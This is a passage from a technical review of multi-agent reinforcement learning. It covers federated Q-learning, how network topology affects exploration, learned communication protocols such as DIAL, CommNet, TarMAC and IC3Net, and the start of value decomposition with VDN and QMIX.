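A simple average works badly in that case. If one robot has visited the west wing and nine have not, its new estimates make up a tenth of the average, and the rest comes from tables that contain nothing new. Woo and colleagues show that such differences can cancel the whole speed-up. They instead weight each agent's entry in proportion to (1 − η)^(−n), where η is the step size and n is the number of times the agent has updated that entry since the last average. With a step size of 0.1, an entry with 20 updates gets 8.2 times the weight of an entry with none, so it makes up 89% of the average of the two. The bound above applies to this weighted average. The weighting doubles the communication, because agents have to send their visit counts along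 with their tables.

Robots in different buildings, or phones on different networks, operate in different environments. Theorists were still working on that case in 2025, in *Parameter-Free Federated TD Learning with Markov Noise in Heterogeneous Environments* and *Achieving Tighter Finite-Time Rates for Heterogeneous Federated Stochastic Approximation under Markovian Sampling*.

### How few exchanges are enough

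It would be cheapest if agents could learn alone and average their tables once at the end. Salgia and Chi (2024), in *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning*, proved that for Q-learning this brings no speed-up in the worst case. Suppose each agent takes n samples of every state-action pair, and the group averages its tables R times. If

R ≤ c / ((1 − γ) log² n)

for a certain constant c, then in some environments the error is at least

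C / (√n log³ n)

where C depends only on γ. The number of agents doesn't appear in this expression, so a thousand agents would have the same lower limit on their error as two. The theorem covers agents that run ordinary Q-learning between averages, with standard step sizes, γ of at least 5/6, and at least four states and two actions. The necessary number of rounds grows with 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, before constants and logarithms. Salgia and Chi prove a similar limit on the number of bits each agent must send, which also grows with the size of the table.

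The reason is that the Q-learning update uses the maximum of the estimated action values. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and an agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 9 or 11. The higher of its two estimates is 11 in three cases out of four, so it averages 10.5. Every agent makes this overestimate, so if 100 agents each take their own maximum and then average the results, they still get 10.5. If they first average their estimates of each action and then take the maximum, they get about 10.06. Agents that work alone for too long build the overestimate into their tables, and later averaging cannot remove it.

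Agents that only estimate how good a fixed policy is don't take a maximum, so they avoid this problem. They can get the full speed-up from a single average at the end, as Salgia and Chi report from earlier work. *Federated TD Learning over Finite-Rate Erasure Channels* (2023) studies the same task over a channel that carries a limited number of bits and loses some messages.

Salgia and Chi also designed an algorithm, Fed-DVR-Q, that needs no more communication than their limit requires, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Each agent averages a large batch of samples into one update and sends a compressed version of the change, instead of making many small, noisy updates between rounds. In simulations of a small problem with three states and two actions, the number of samples each agent needed fell in inverse proportion to the number of agents as the group grew from 5 to 25, while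 the amount each agent had to send stayed the same.

### How pooled results can end exploration

In these proofs, an agent either samples every state-action pair from a simulator or follows a fixed policy, so what it learns does not affect which data it collects. But most agents try promising actions more often, so a misleading result also changes what they do next.

Suppose a new option succeeds 60% of the time, and an agent drops it for good if it succeeds in fewer than half of its trials. An agent with five trials drops it with probability 0.317. If five agents pool their results, they have 25 trials, and the probability falls to 0.154. Pooling makes each agent less likely to drop the option by mistake, but if one drops it, they all do. If the five agents don't share results, the probability that they all drop it is 0.317⁵, or about 0.003.

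Separate agents do worse if the new option succeeds only 40% of the time. The table compares the two arrangements.

| | Five agents pool 25 trials | Five agents use 5 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents that drop the good option | 0.77 | 1.59 |
| Chance that all drop the good option | 0.154 | 0.003 |
| Chance that at least one keeps the poor option | 0.154 | 0.852 |

Pooling is better if the agents have to decide once and then stop learning. If they continue learning, an agent that sticks with a poor option will collect more results and probably correct its mistake. But if the whole group drops a good option, it gets no more results about that option, so the mistake is permanent. The group can therefore benefit from having its members learn separately at first and compare results later.

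### Zollman's scientists

The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studied this problem in simulated communities of scientists, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each scientist chooses between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Scientists use the treatment that seems better, then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of their neighbours in the network. Trials of the old treatment give no information about the new one.

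In Zollman's introductory example, four researchers believe with probabilities 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that the new treatment is better. It is in fact better, but only the last two researchers try it, and both get mildly discouraging results. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When all four learn of both results, their beliefs fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and nobody tries the new treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only its own result, its belief would have fallen only to about 0.56, and it would have tried the treatment again.

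Zollman then simulated whole communities, with 10,000 runs for each network. Communities settled on the better treatment more often in a ring, where each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, than in a fully connected network, where everyone sees everything, but the fully connected network was much faster. Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six researchers. Among those with six, networks with fewer links did better, and the share of possible links present predicted success better than any other common measure. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers switched treatment in the fully connected network as in the most reliable one.

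In 2010, Zollman got the same benefit by giving researchers more extreme initial beliefs, which take more evidence to change. The community needs a variety of opinions for a while, but must eventually agree. Zollman warns, in a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, that combining few links with extreme beliefs keeps opinions varied for too long and works worse than either method alone.

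*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit of having fewer links often vanished. In Zollman's version, the old treatment succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, raising the new treatment's success rate to 51% cut the ring's advantage over the fully connected network to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% eliminated the advantage. The advantage also shrank when researchers ran more trials per round or when the community was larger. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better treatment in 100% of runs and the fully connected network in 99.12%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the fully connected network took 20.

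So fewer links help only when the options are hard to tell apart and data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the fully connected network become more reliable than the ring in this model, but they did see this in a related model, which Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman published in 2016. Its eight agents usually choose the action with the best average result so far, but sometimes explore by trying the other. Agents earned more in the ring when they explored 5% of the time, and more in the fully connected network when they explored 35% of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that when data are scarce, there are better remedies than withholding them. A community can let its members explore more, or require more evidence before anyone gives up on an option.

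Many reinforcement learners already explore at random in this way, which should make them less vulnerable than Zollman's scientists. But a good solution often requires several unusual actions in a row. An agent that makes 1% of its moves at random makes two random moves in a row only once in 10,000 attempts, and they will rarely be the right two. For such tasks, a little random exploration does little to prevent the group from settling too early.

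### A thousand agents on a random network

Adjodah, Calacci and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Communication Topologies Between Learning Agents in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents learning to control simulated walking bodies also do better with fewer links. They used evolution strategies, a method that searches directly for good neural-network weights. Each agent makes a small random change to its weights, tries them out, and then moves towards the changed weights of other agents, in proportion to the rewards those weights earned. For agent j, the update is

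θ_j ← θ_j + (α / Nσ²) Σ_i a_ij R_i (θ_i + σε_i − θ_j)

Here θ_i is agent i's weights, σε_i is its random change, R_i is the reward it earned, and α is the step size. The term a_ij represents the topology and is 1 if agents i and j are linked and 0 otherwise.

In a first test with 100 agents, a random network did best of four types and the fully connected one did worst. The main tests used 1,000 agents. Each possible link in the random network had a 50% chance of being present, so an agent received information from about 500 others. The table shows average rewards over six runs.

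| Simulated body | Fully connected | Random network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (MuJoCo) | 4,496 | 4,938 | 10% |
| Half-cheetah (MuJoCo) | 1,571 | 7,014 | 346% |
| Hopper (MuJoCo) | 1,506 | 3,811 | 153% |
| Humanoid (MuJoCo) | 762 | 6,847 | 799% |
| Humanoid (Roboschool) | 364 | 429 | 18% |

On the Roboschool humanoid, 1,000 agents in a random network did about as well as 3,000 fully connected ones, and networks with fewer links did better still. Adjodah and colleagues attribute the gains to a wider search, in which different clusters of agents explore different weights. They also derived an upper limit on how much the agents' updates can differ from one another. The limit was lowest for fully connected networks, but updates in a network with a higher limit don't necessarily differ more.

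Another part of the design makes this explanation less certain. In each iteration, there was an 80% chance that all agents would replace their weights with those of the best performer, so they used the network in only about one iteration in five and seldom had time to drift far apart. Copying the best performer was not enough by itself, since agents that copied without a network learned almost nothing, and fully connected agents that copied still did worse than those in the random network. The gains may come partly from step size. The update divides by the total number of agents, not by the number of neighbours, so halving the links roughly halves the total pull on each agent. Adjodah and colleagues kept the other settings fixed and did not report a test with smaller steps in the fully connected network.

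### Sharing experience in changing groups

*Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues, 2022) describes SAPIENS, the experiment closest to the pooled-trials example. Ten deep Q-learners each played their own copy of a crafting game, in which a player combines two elements to make a new one. After an attempt, an agent could copy a random sample of transitions from its replay buffer into its neighbours' buffers. The network's topology determined which agents were neighbours.

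- In the fully connected network, every agent shared with all the others.
- In the ring, each agent shared with two neighbours.
- In the small-world network, most links were local, but a few random ones connected distant agents.
- In the changing network, agents worked in pairs, and from time to time one of them visited another pair for ten attempts.

The agents faced three tasks. The simplest had a single path, on which each new element led to the next. In the second, two paths each led to a moderate reward, but an agent that went partway along both could combine the results to open a third path with a higher reward. The third task had ten separate paths, one of which was the best. The table shows how often, across 20 runs, at least one agent in the group found the best solution.

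| Task | No sharing | Ring | Small world | Fully connected | Changing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging paths | 40% | 20% | 30% | 0% | 65% or 75% |
| Best of ten paths | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 60% |

On the merging paths, the network with changing pairs did significantly better than the ring and the fully connected network, but its lead over agents that shared nothing was not statistically significant. On the ten paths, it did significantly better than every other arrangement. Nisioti and colleagues had tuned the length and frequency of visits on the merging paths, which may have inflated the changing network's results there. The ten-path result is better evidence because they used the same settings on a different task.

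The fully connected groups failed much as the pooled-trials example suggests. On the merging paths, the agents' combined replay buffers contained less varied experience than those of most other groups. Nisioti and colleagues saw the process more directly in a small grid game, where a nearby diamond draws agents away from a larger reward. A fully connected group of 20 discovered the larger reward early in training but ended up going for the smaller one.

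Agents that never shared had a different problem on the ten paths. Each had to explore and reject nine paths on its own to find the best one, and none did so in 20 million steps. Their combined experience was also less varied than that of any other group. When agents worked in pairs, different pairs could explore different paths and then share what they found when an agent visited another pair.

Even on the single path, sharing had a benefit that success rates don't measure. It cut the time until all ten agents had solved the task from 830,000 steps to between about 300,000 and 360,000, depending on the network. The first agent to solve the task took about 236,000 steps without sharing, and no fewer with it. How much a group gains from sharing can therefore depend on whether one good solution is enough, as in designing a chip, or every agent has to perform well, as in a fleet of robots.

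Even in groups of up to 50 agents, the fully connected network failed to find the best path on the two harder tasks, while the ring, the small-world network and the changing pairs improved as groups grew. The federated proofs suggest that more agents will always help, but they assume that the agents will explore enough.

The amount of sharing also mattered. In the grid game, the fully connected group did well when agents shared one or six transitions after every attempt, but worse when they shared 36 at a time. The changing network succeeded in almost every setting, with occasional failures only when agents shared very little. A fully connected group may therefore need to share less at a time rather than change its network. The language models that Amico and colleagues trained also did best with limited sharing, but that experiment did not compare different ways of connecting the agents.

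Choosing which transitions to share by their prediction error helped in SUPER but worsened performance in SAPIENS. The SAPIENS agents also used these errors as priorities when sampling from their own buffers, and a received transition kept the sender's priority even if the receiver could already predict it well. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that receivers recalculate the priority using their own value estimates.

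In a simpler schedule, all ten agents alternated between learning alone and sharing with everyone. On both of the harder tasks, the best schedule tested was 100 attempts alone followed by 10 with full sharing. Short, very frequent visits between pairs led the group to a poorer solution on the merging-paths task, where agents had to stay apart long enough to develop both halves of the answer. But the same visits worked best on the ten-paths task, because they spread news of the paths already explored.

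## How do agents learn what to say, to whom and when?

The agents in the crafting game shared transitions in a format their designers had fixed. During a task, a teammate usually needs something shorter and more timely, such as a warning that a car is about to enter a junction. Designers can write such messages by hand if they know in advance which facts will matter. If they don't, they can give the agents a channel for sending symbols or numbers, which mean nothing at first, and let the agents work out how to use them.

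The sender and the receiver then have to learn at the same time. The sender gets no reward for a good message until the receiver responds to it correctly, and the receiver gains nothing by attending to messages until they depend on what the sender has seen.

### Learning from the receiver's error

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) tested two ways around this problem. The first, RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), treats a message as another kind of action. Each agent's neural network outputs one Q-value for every action and one for every message, and the agent picks one action and one message at each step. With five actions and four messages, the network needs nine outputs rather than one for each of the 20 combinations. If the team does well after a message, ordinary Q-learning raises the value of sending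 it. Foerster and colleagues turned off the replay buffer because old transitions record what a message led to when teammates still interpreted it differently.

DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning) makes more use of centralised training than RIAL does. During training, the sender's output goes straight into the receiver's network as a real number. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each number in the network would change the final error. In DIAL the message is one of those numbers, so the calculation continues back through the channel into the sender's network. A RIAL sender learns only how well things went after its message, while a DIAL sender also learns whether a higher or lower number would have reduced the receiver's error.

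During the task, the channel carries only single bits, so DIAL treats the message m differently in the two phases:

training: m̂ = logistic(m + noise)

task: m̂ = 1 if m > 0, otherwise 0

The logistic function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The noise makes messages near the middle of that range hard to tell apart, so the sender learns to give the function numbers far from zero, which remain distinguishable after the later rounding. Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential.

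A small game shows why the receiver's error helps the sender learn. The sender sees a bit s, and the receiver sees a bit t and chooses an action a, which is 0 or 1. The team earns +1 if s + t + a is even and −1 if it is odd. Until the receiver has learned to use the message, every message earns 0 on average, so a RIAL sender has no reason to prefer one message over another.

Suppose that in the receiver's untrained network, a higher message happens to slightly raise the Q-value of choosing a = t and lower the Q-value of the other action. When s is 0, choosing a = t earns +1, more than the network predicted, and a higher message would have raised that prediction. The other action earns −1, less than predicted, and a higher message would have lowered that prediction. Training therefore pushes the message up when s is 0, whichever action the receiver takes. By the same reasoning, it pushes the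 message down when s is 1. The sender's messages begin to differ depending on s, so the receiver can start to learn from them.

The main test was based on a riddle about prisoners. Each day, a randomly chosen prisoner enters a room with a light, sees whether it is on, and may switch it. The prisoner may also announce that everyone has now visited the room. The team earns 1 if the announcement is correct, −1 if it is false, and 0 if nobody makes one in time. The prisoners can communicate only through the light, which carries one bit. With four prisoners and ten days, a single agent has 4^88,572 possible policies.

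With three prisoners, both methods found the best policy within 5,000 attempts, with or without a shared network, and DIAL with a shared network was fastest. From the third day on, the light showed whether one or two prisoners had already visited. With four prisoners, DIAL with a shared network did best. DIAL with separate networks did about as well as RIAL with a shared network, and RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents with no channel at all. A shared network probably makes it easier to agree on a protocol, because the network that learns to send messages also interprets them.

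In another test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging four bits, one at a time. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed. But DIAL needs access to every agent's network during training. Agents that must learn over a real channel, with no central trainer, can use RIAL but not DIAL.

### Broadcasting an average

A prisoner reads one light, but a car at a junction may receive messages from many other cars at once. Systems developed since DIAL differ mainly in who receives a message and how the receiver combines several. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) reviewed 29 publications and found that no structure is best for every problem.

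The simplest structure sends everything to everyone. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced CommNet, in which each of J agents holds a vector of numbers, h, computed from what it has observed. In each round of communication, agent j receives the average of the other agents' vectors and uses it to update its own:

c_j = (1 / (J − 1)) Σ_{k≠j} h_k

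h_j ← f(h_j, c_j)

All agents use the same network f. After one or more rounds, each agent chooses an action from its final vector. As in DIAL, errors flow back through the channel, so the agents learn what to put in their vectors. The average has the same length for any number of agents, so agents can join or leave without changing the network.

However, averaging can discard information. Suppose each car sends its position, and a receiver hears from cars at (2, 8) and (8, 2). The average is (5, 5), the same as if both cars were at (5, 5), so a receiver about to enter that cell can't tell whether it is empty. Longer vectors can avoid this. If each cell has its own entry, the average has a half in the entry for each occupied cell. But the agents have to learn such a code, and a single urgent message still counts for less as the team grows. With 20 cars, it makes up one nineteenth of the average.

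Sukhbaatar and colleagues first tested CommNet on a game with five levers. Five agents are drawn at random from a pool of 500, and each must pull a different lever knowing only its own identity number. CommNet agents trained by reward covered 94% of the levers on average, compared with 59% for agents without communication and 67% for choosing at random.

In a traffic junction with up to ten cars, each seeing only the cells around it, cars using the best version of CommNet had collisions in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 9.4% for cars without communication and 8.4% for cars that chose symbols by trial and error, much as in RIAL. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting errors flow through the channel. Many of the CommNet cars' vectors were close to zero. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest that the cars had learned to stay quiet when they had nothing useful to add, because every vector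 affects the average that the others receive.

If 20 agents each send a separate message to every other agent, they send 380 messages per round. If each message is a vector of 50 32-bit numbers, the agents send about 600,000 bits each round before any of them acts.

### Weighing messages by relevance

The same report can be vital to one agent and useless to another. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one. Each sender i broadcasts a value v_i, which is the content of the message, and a signature k_i, which indicates what kind of agent could use it. Each receiver j produces a query q_j, which indicates what it needs. The closer the match between query and signature, the greater the weight:

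α_ji = exp(q_j · k_i / √d) / Σ_n exp(q_j · k_n / √d)

c_j = Σ_i α_ji v_i

Here d is the number of entries in a signature, and the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Language models use this same attention mechanism between words. The agents learn their signatures and queries from the team's reward alone.

For example, suppose an agent is looking for something blue, and three teammates report their positions. The four entries of a signature have come to stand for red, green, blue and yellow, and the agent's query is (0, 0, 4, 0).

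| Sender | Sees | Signature | Value (position) | q · k / √d | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blue | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (30, 10) | 8 / 2 = 4 | 0.965 |
| B | Red | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (5, 40) | 0 | 0.018 |
| C | Green | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (20, 20) | 0 | 0.018 |

The weighted sum is (29.4, 10.7), close to A's position, while a plain average would be (18.3, 23.3), where there is no agent. Attention filters out irrelevant messages but still blends the relevant ones. If C also saw something blue, A and C would each get a weight of about 0.495, and the result would be near (25, 15), where there is nothing blue.

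Das and colleagues tested TarMAC on a network of four junctions with up to 20 cars. Cars without messages got through safely in 74.1% of attempts, CommNet cars in 78.9%, and TarMAC cars in 84.6%. When TarMAC cars exchanged two rounds of messages before each move, their success rate rose to 97.1%, a larger gain than attention had given TarMAC over CommNet. Further rounds added nothing. Longer messages helped much less than the second round did, and messages whose value was a single number did almost as well as those with 64.

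Attention doesn't save bandwidth, because a receiver needs a message's signature to weigh it, and TarMAC sends the value along with the signature. It also adds computation. With 20 agents, each round needs 400 weights, since each agent also weighs its own message. Each receiver's weights add up to 1, so an extra sender takes some weight from the others. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that TarMAC did poorly or failed to train in some experiments, and that scoring each message separately, without making the weights add up to 1, worked better.

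### Deciding when to send

To save bandwidth, an agent has to decide whether to send a message before it does so. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, added a gate to CommNet. In their system, IC3Net, a small network reads agent k's vector and sets a gate g_k to 1 (send) or 0 (stay silent). The others then receive

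c_j = (1 / (J − 1)) C Σ_{k≠j} g_k h_k

where C is a matrix that the agents learn. Opening or closing a gate is an all-or-nothing choice, so backpropagation can't adjust it directly. IC3Net trains it by trial and error, making a choice more likely if high rewards follow. Each agent also learns from its own reward instead of the team's average, which makes credit assignment easier.

Singh and colleagues studied the gates in a game where predators with limited sight look for a stationary prey. The prey could also send messages, but it learned to keep silent, since a message would help the predators find it. When the predators competed for the reward, they communicated while searching and stopped once they had reached the prey. When they shared the benefit, they communicated almost all the time. Agents in a cooperative team have little reason to close the gate if sending messages carries no penalty.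 Singh and colleagues suggest leaving it open in such tasks, which also speeds up training.

The gate was always open in IC3Net's own traffic tests. On the medium junction, where cars could see only their own position, IC3Net succeeded in 89.3% of attempts and CommNet in 54.3%. On the hard junction, the figures were 72.4% and 50.2%. With the gate open, these gains come from the individual rewards and don't measure the value of learning when to send. The reward for a cooperative team that needs to save bandwidth has to include a penalty for messages, as it does in Pynadath and Tambe's model.

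A gate trained only by reward is also hard to interpret. *When to Communicate* (2026) criticises IC3Net's gate for having no explicit measure of how uncertain an agent is or how much agents' beliefs differ. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2025) describes two systems that use simpler rules. In one, agents communicate when their confidence is low, and in the other, an agent stays silent if its message would be much like its last one.

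Gates and attention can be combined. Das and colleagues replaced IC3Net's average of messages with TarMAC's attention-weighted sum in the predator game. This reduced the average number of steps that ten predators needed on a 20×20 grid from 52.4 to 41.7, and two rounds of messages reduced it to 35.6.

### Passing messages along a graph

Agents can also save messages by communicating only with their neighbours. Researchers represent the team as a graph, in which each agent is a node and each link is a channel. Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication*, compare twelve systems of this type and give a general formula for one round:

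h_i ← ψ( h_i , ⊕_{j∈N(i)} φ(h_i, h_j, e_ji) )

N(i) is the set of agent i's neighbours. The function φ turns neighbour j's vector into a message, and may also use e_ji, which holds facts about the link, such as its length. The operator ⊕ combines the messages, for example by taking their sum, average or maximum, and ψ updates agent i's own vector. In CommNet, all agents are neighbours and ⊕ is an average. With attention, ⊕ is a weighted sum.

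Information travels one link per round. Suppose four agents stand in a line, A–B–C–D, and only A can see the prey. B learns about it after one round, C after two, and D after three. Each agent has to fit everything it has heard into a vector of fixed length, so details can be lost.

The saving in messages depends on how far information has to travel. If 20 agents form a ring, each round takes 40 messages, and after two rounds each agent has information from its four nearest teammates. That takes 80 messages, compared with 380 for a full broadcast. But reaching the agent on the opposite side of the ring takes ten rounds and 400 messages.

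In 2016, Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested CommNet on a hard traffic task. Cars collided in 21.1% of attempts when they communicated only with their neighbours, and in 22.5% when they broadcast to every car. The difference was small given the spread between runs, so cars did no worse by ignoring distant traffic.

To send fewer messages, agents can exchange vectors once and then carry out the remaining rounds using only what they have received, but they then learn nothing about agents beyond their neighbours. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues point out that one agent's picture of a neighbour may also differ from that neighbour's picture of itself.

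Some graph systems have a central node that collects every agent's vector, builds the graph and sends back the results. Four of the twelve need this node during the task, which may be realistic in a warehouse but not for a fleet of drones. Others use it only in training. Few of the systems were tested under realistic limits. The largest team had 60 agents, and only one system was tested with limited bandwidth.

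### Choosing the precision of a message

A gate allows either a full message or none. In *Learning What to Say and How Precisely*, Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025) let agents choose how many bits to use. However, rounding a number to a few bits blocks backpropagation, because a tiny change in the number usually leaves the rounded value the same.

Their method, which extends earlier work, gets around this with random noise that both agents know. Suppose an agent wants to send 2.3 over a channel that carries only whole numbers. It adds noise of 0.4 to get 2.7, then rounds that and sends 3. The receiver generates the same noise and subtracts it, which gives 2.6. Over many messages, the error behaves like random noise that doesn't depend on the original number, so backpropagation can treat the message as the original plus noise. The two agents' random number generators have to stay synchronised.

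Larger whole numbers take more bits, so training includes a penalty for each number z in a message:

log₂(2|z| / δ + 1)

where δ is the spacing of the values that the channel can carry. With δ = 1, the penalty is 1 for z = 0.5 and 3 for z = 3.5. It is an upper limit on the expected number of bits, and it pushes agents to use small numbers for things they often need to say.

In a small test, a speaker told a listener which of six places on an 8×8 grid was the goal. The most common goal came up 51.5% of the time, and the speaker learned to use an average of 0.25 bits for it, mostly by sending nothing. The rarest goal came up 0.3% of the time and took 16 bits. Kapoor and colleagues compare these message lengths with the six bits needed to number all 64 cells. The average message was 4.75 bits long, but a designer who knew the six possible goals could have numbered them with three bits.

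The results were stronger on harder tasks. Kapoor and colleagues added their method to IC3Net, TarMAC and two graph systems, and tested them on predator-prey, traffic and simulated football. The method cut bandwidth by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Success rates mostly stayed the same or rose, though they varied widely between runs on the hardest tasks. In nearly every environment, a standard Transformer, the type of network behind language models, offered one of the best trade-offs between success and bandwidth. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that specially designed communication structures may matter less than learning how precise to be. However, the Transformer also has some structure, because its agents exchange attention keys and values, much as TarMAC's do.

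### Choosing partners by travel time

Many systems limit communication to agents within a certain distance. However, two robots on either side of a wall may be a metre apart but need 40 steps to reach each other. *Interference-Aware K-Step Reachable Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets an agent communicate only with agents it could reach within K moves through the environment.

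The distance from one agent to another is the expected number of steps by the best route. It can differ by direction, for example at a one-way door. Cheng and colleagues multiply this distance by a penalty for interference, so a short route past enemy units can count as longer than a safe detour. Recalculating every distance at every step would be slow, so the system keeps a map with three layers. One holds walls, which rarely change, another holds doors and similar rules, and the third holds threats, which can change at any moment. The system updates a layer only when something in it changes, and recalculates distances only near the change.

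Cheng and colleagues report win rates at least 4.58 times those of the systems they compared against in StarCraft battles on maps with mazes and dense obstacles. Those systems included QMIX and one that chooses partners by straight-line distance. These maps suit the method because straight-line distance is most misleading where there are many walls. On open ground, the method would choose mostly the same partners as a system using straight-line distance.

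### Using one protocol for several tasks

Agents that invent a protocol for one task usually have to learn a new one for the next. Chen and colleagues describe learned protocols as hard to interpret and closely tied to the environment and reward used in training. Agents that trained separately may not understand each other at all.

Zhu and colleagues trained agents on several tasks at once with a common protocol. The system describes each object an agent can see with the same set of features, such as position and speed. The number of visible objects varies between tasks, so a Transformer turns the descriptions into a message of fixed length. The system then scores each possible pair of sender and receiver from 0 to 1, drops messages between pairs that score below a threshold, and scales down the rest. During training, a separate network learns to predict the sender's action from its message,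 which encourages agents to send information about what they are going to do.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on multi-task versions of StarCraft battles, football and a game of their own. It did better than multi-task systems without communication and single-task systems with or without it. However, all its agents trained together, so the results don't show that agents that hadn't trained with them could use the protocol.

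Agents that have never trained together can use human language as a shared protocol. Wittner describes a method that gives agents an extra training signal to bring their messages closer to natural language, so that people can read them and new agents can take part without further training. Chen and colleagues describe work that builds a pre-trained language model into the agents, so that their protocol takes on some of the structure of human language instead of developing from arbitrary symbols. Agents that are themselves language models can skip learning a protocol and write to each other in words.

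### Matching the structure to the task

Published comparisons mostly measure reward or learning speed. Wittner found that researchers rarely measure bandwidth, memory and running time consistently, so any advice on which structure to choose must rest on a few direct tests.

Communication tends to help more when agents can see less. In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' traffic junction, the advantage of communicating grew as the cars' range of vision shrank. Cars that could see no other traffic still avoided collisions in about 90% of attempts by exchanging messages.

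Attention is worth its extra computation mainly when agents need different facts. Das and colleagues showed this with four agents looking for coloured shapes on a grid. The table gives the agents' success rates.

| Task | No messages | Average | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All look for red, 30×30 | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| All look for red, 50×50 | 83.6% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Different colours, 50×50 | 69.1% | 82.4% | 85.8% |

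When the agents had the same goal, the average worked as well as attention. Even when they had different goals, the two differed by only 3.4 percentage points, with standard errors of 2.1 and 2.5 points.

Broadcasting suits teams that have to act together, but it can hinder agents that should spread out. In Singh and colleagues' StarCraft tests, ten marines fighting as a group won 88.0% of battles with CommNet and 87.4% with IC3Net. When ten medics had to search a map for an enemy, CommNet succeeded in only 9.2% of attempts, while agents with the same kind of reward but no messages succeeded in 18.0%. Singh and colleagues observed that CommNet agents tended to gather in one place and then explore together. IC3Net succeeded in 64.2% of attempts, though its results varied widely. The search task is an exception to Wittner's claim that broadcast systems consistently do better than silent ones.

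In a large team, a hierarchy can carry information further than a graph of neighbours with a similar number of messages. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues describe LSC, in which ordinary agents send messages only to nearby leaders, and the leaders exchange what they have learned and report back. With 16 ordinary agents that each have one leader, and four leaders that can all reach one another, this takes 16 messages to the leaders, 12 between leaders and 16 back, for a total of 44. The ring of 20 agents needed 40 messages just to reach immediate neighbours. But each leader has to summarise several agents' reports in one vector, so a hierarchy works best when distant agents need only a summary.

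Agents that have no communication channel during a task can still communicate through their actions, as ants do with scent trails. These signals are ambiguous, and an action chosen partly as a signal may be less effective for the task itself. Wittner describes a 2023 method that starts training with attention-based messages and gradually removes them, so that agents learn to convey the same information through their actions. By the end of training, the agents sent no messages and performed about as well as agents that did. The method requires that agents' actions affect one another's surroundings, because otherwise teammates have nothing to observe.

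## How does QMIX turn one team reward into separate decisions?

In many teams, agents cannot communicate during the task, but they still have to learn to choose actions that fit together from one reward for the whole team. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) proposed training them with an extra neural network, the mixing network, which the team needs only during training. The mixing network combines one value from each agent into a prediction of the team's total future reward. When the prediction is wrong, the error passes back through the network and corrects each agent's values.

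### One reward and too many joint actions

The most direct approach, treating the team as a single learner with a Q-value for every joint action, requires kⁿ values for n agents with k actions each. In one StarCraft test, 27 marines fight 30 others, and each marine's network scores 36 actions: four moves, stopping, a null action for dead units, and an attack on each of the 30 enemies. The team therefore has 36²⁷, or about 10⁴², joint actions. If each marine could choose by comparing only its own actions, the team would need 27 × 36 = 972 values.

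A central learner can fail even with two agents. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe teams in which one agent did the work and the other became "lazy". They compare this to a football team rewarded for the number of goals it scores. Once one player becomes the better scorer, the weaker player's shots lead to worse results on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting.

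Independent Q-learning, which Tan's benchmark hunters used, goes to the other extreme. Each agent keeps its own Q-values and treats the team's reward as if it were its own. The number of values stays small, and each agent can act alone, but agents also learn from rewards they did nothing to earn. Suppose a robot delivers a package for 5 points while its partner, out of sight, turns a corner. The partner's update then raises its Q-value for turning that corner. These errors would average out if the other robot's behaviour stayed the same, but that behaviour keeps changing because the other robot is learning too.

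### Adding the agents' values together

Sunehag and colleagues' method, the value decomposition network (VDN), lies between these extremes. It assumes that the joint value is roughly a sum,

Q_tot = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + Q_2(h_2, a_2) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n)

where h_i is what agent i has observed and done so far, and a_i is its action. The training procedure compares only the sum with the team's reward. Suppose two agents' values are 3 and 4, and the evidence suggests that their joint action is worth 10. Two independent learners would each move their own value towards 10. VDN finds that the sum is 3 too low and raises both values until they add up to 10.

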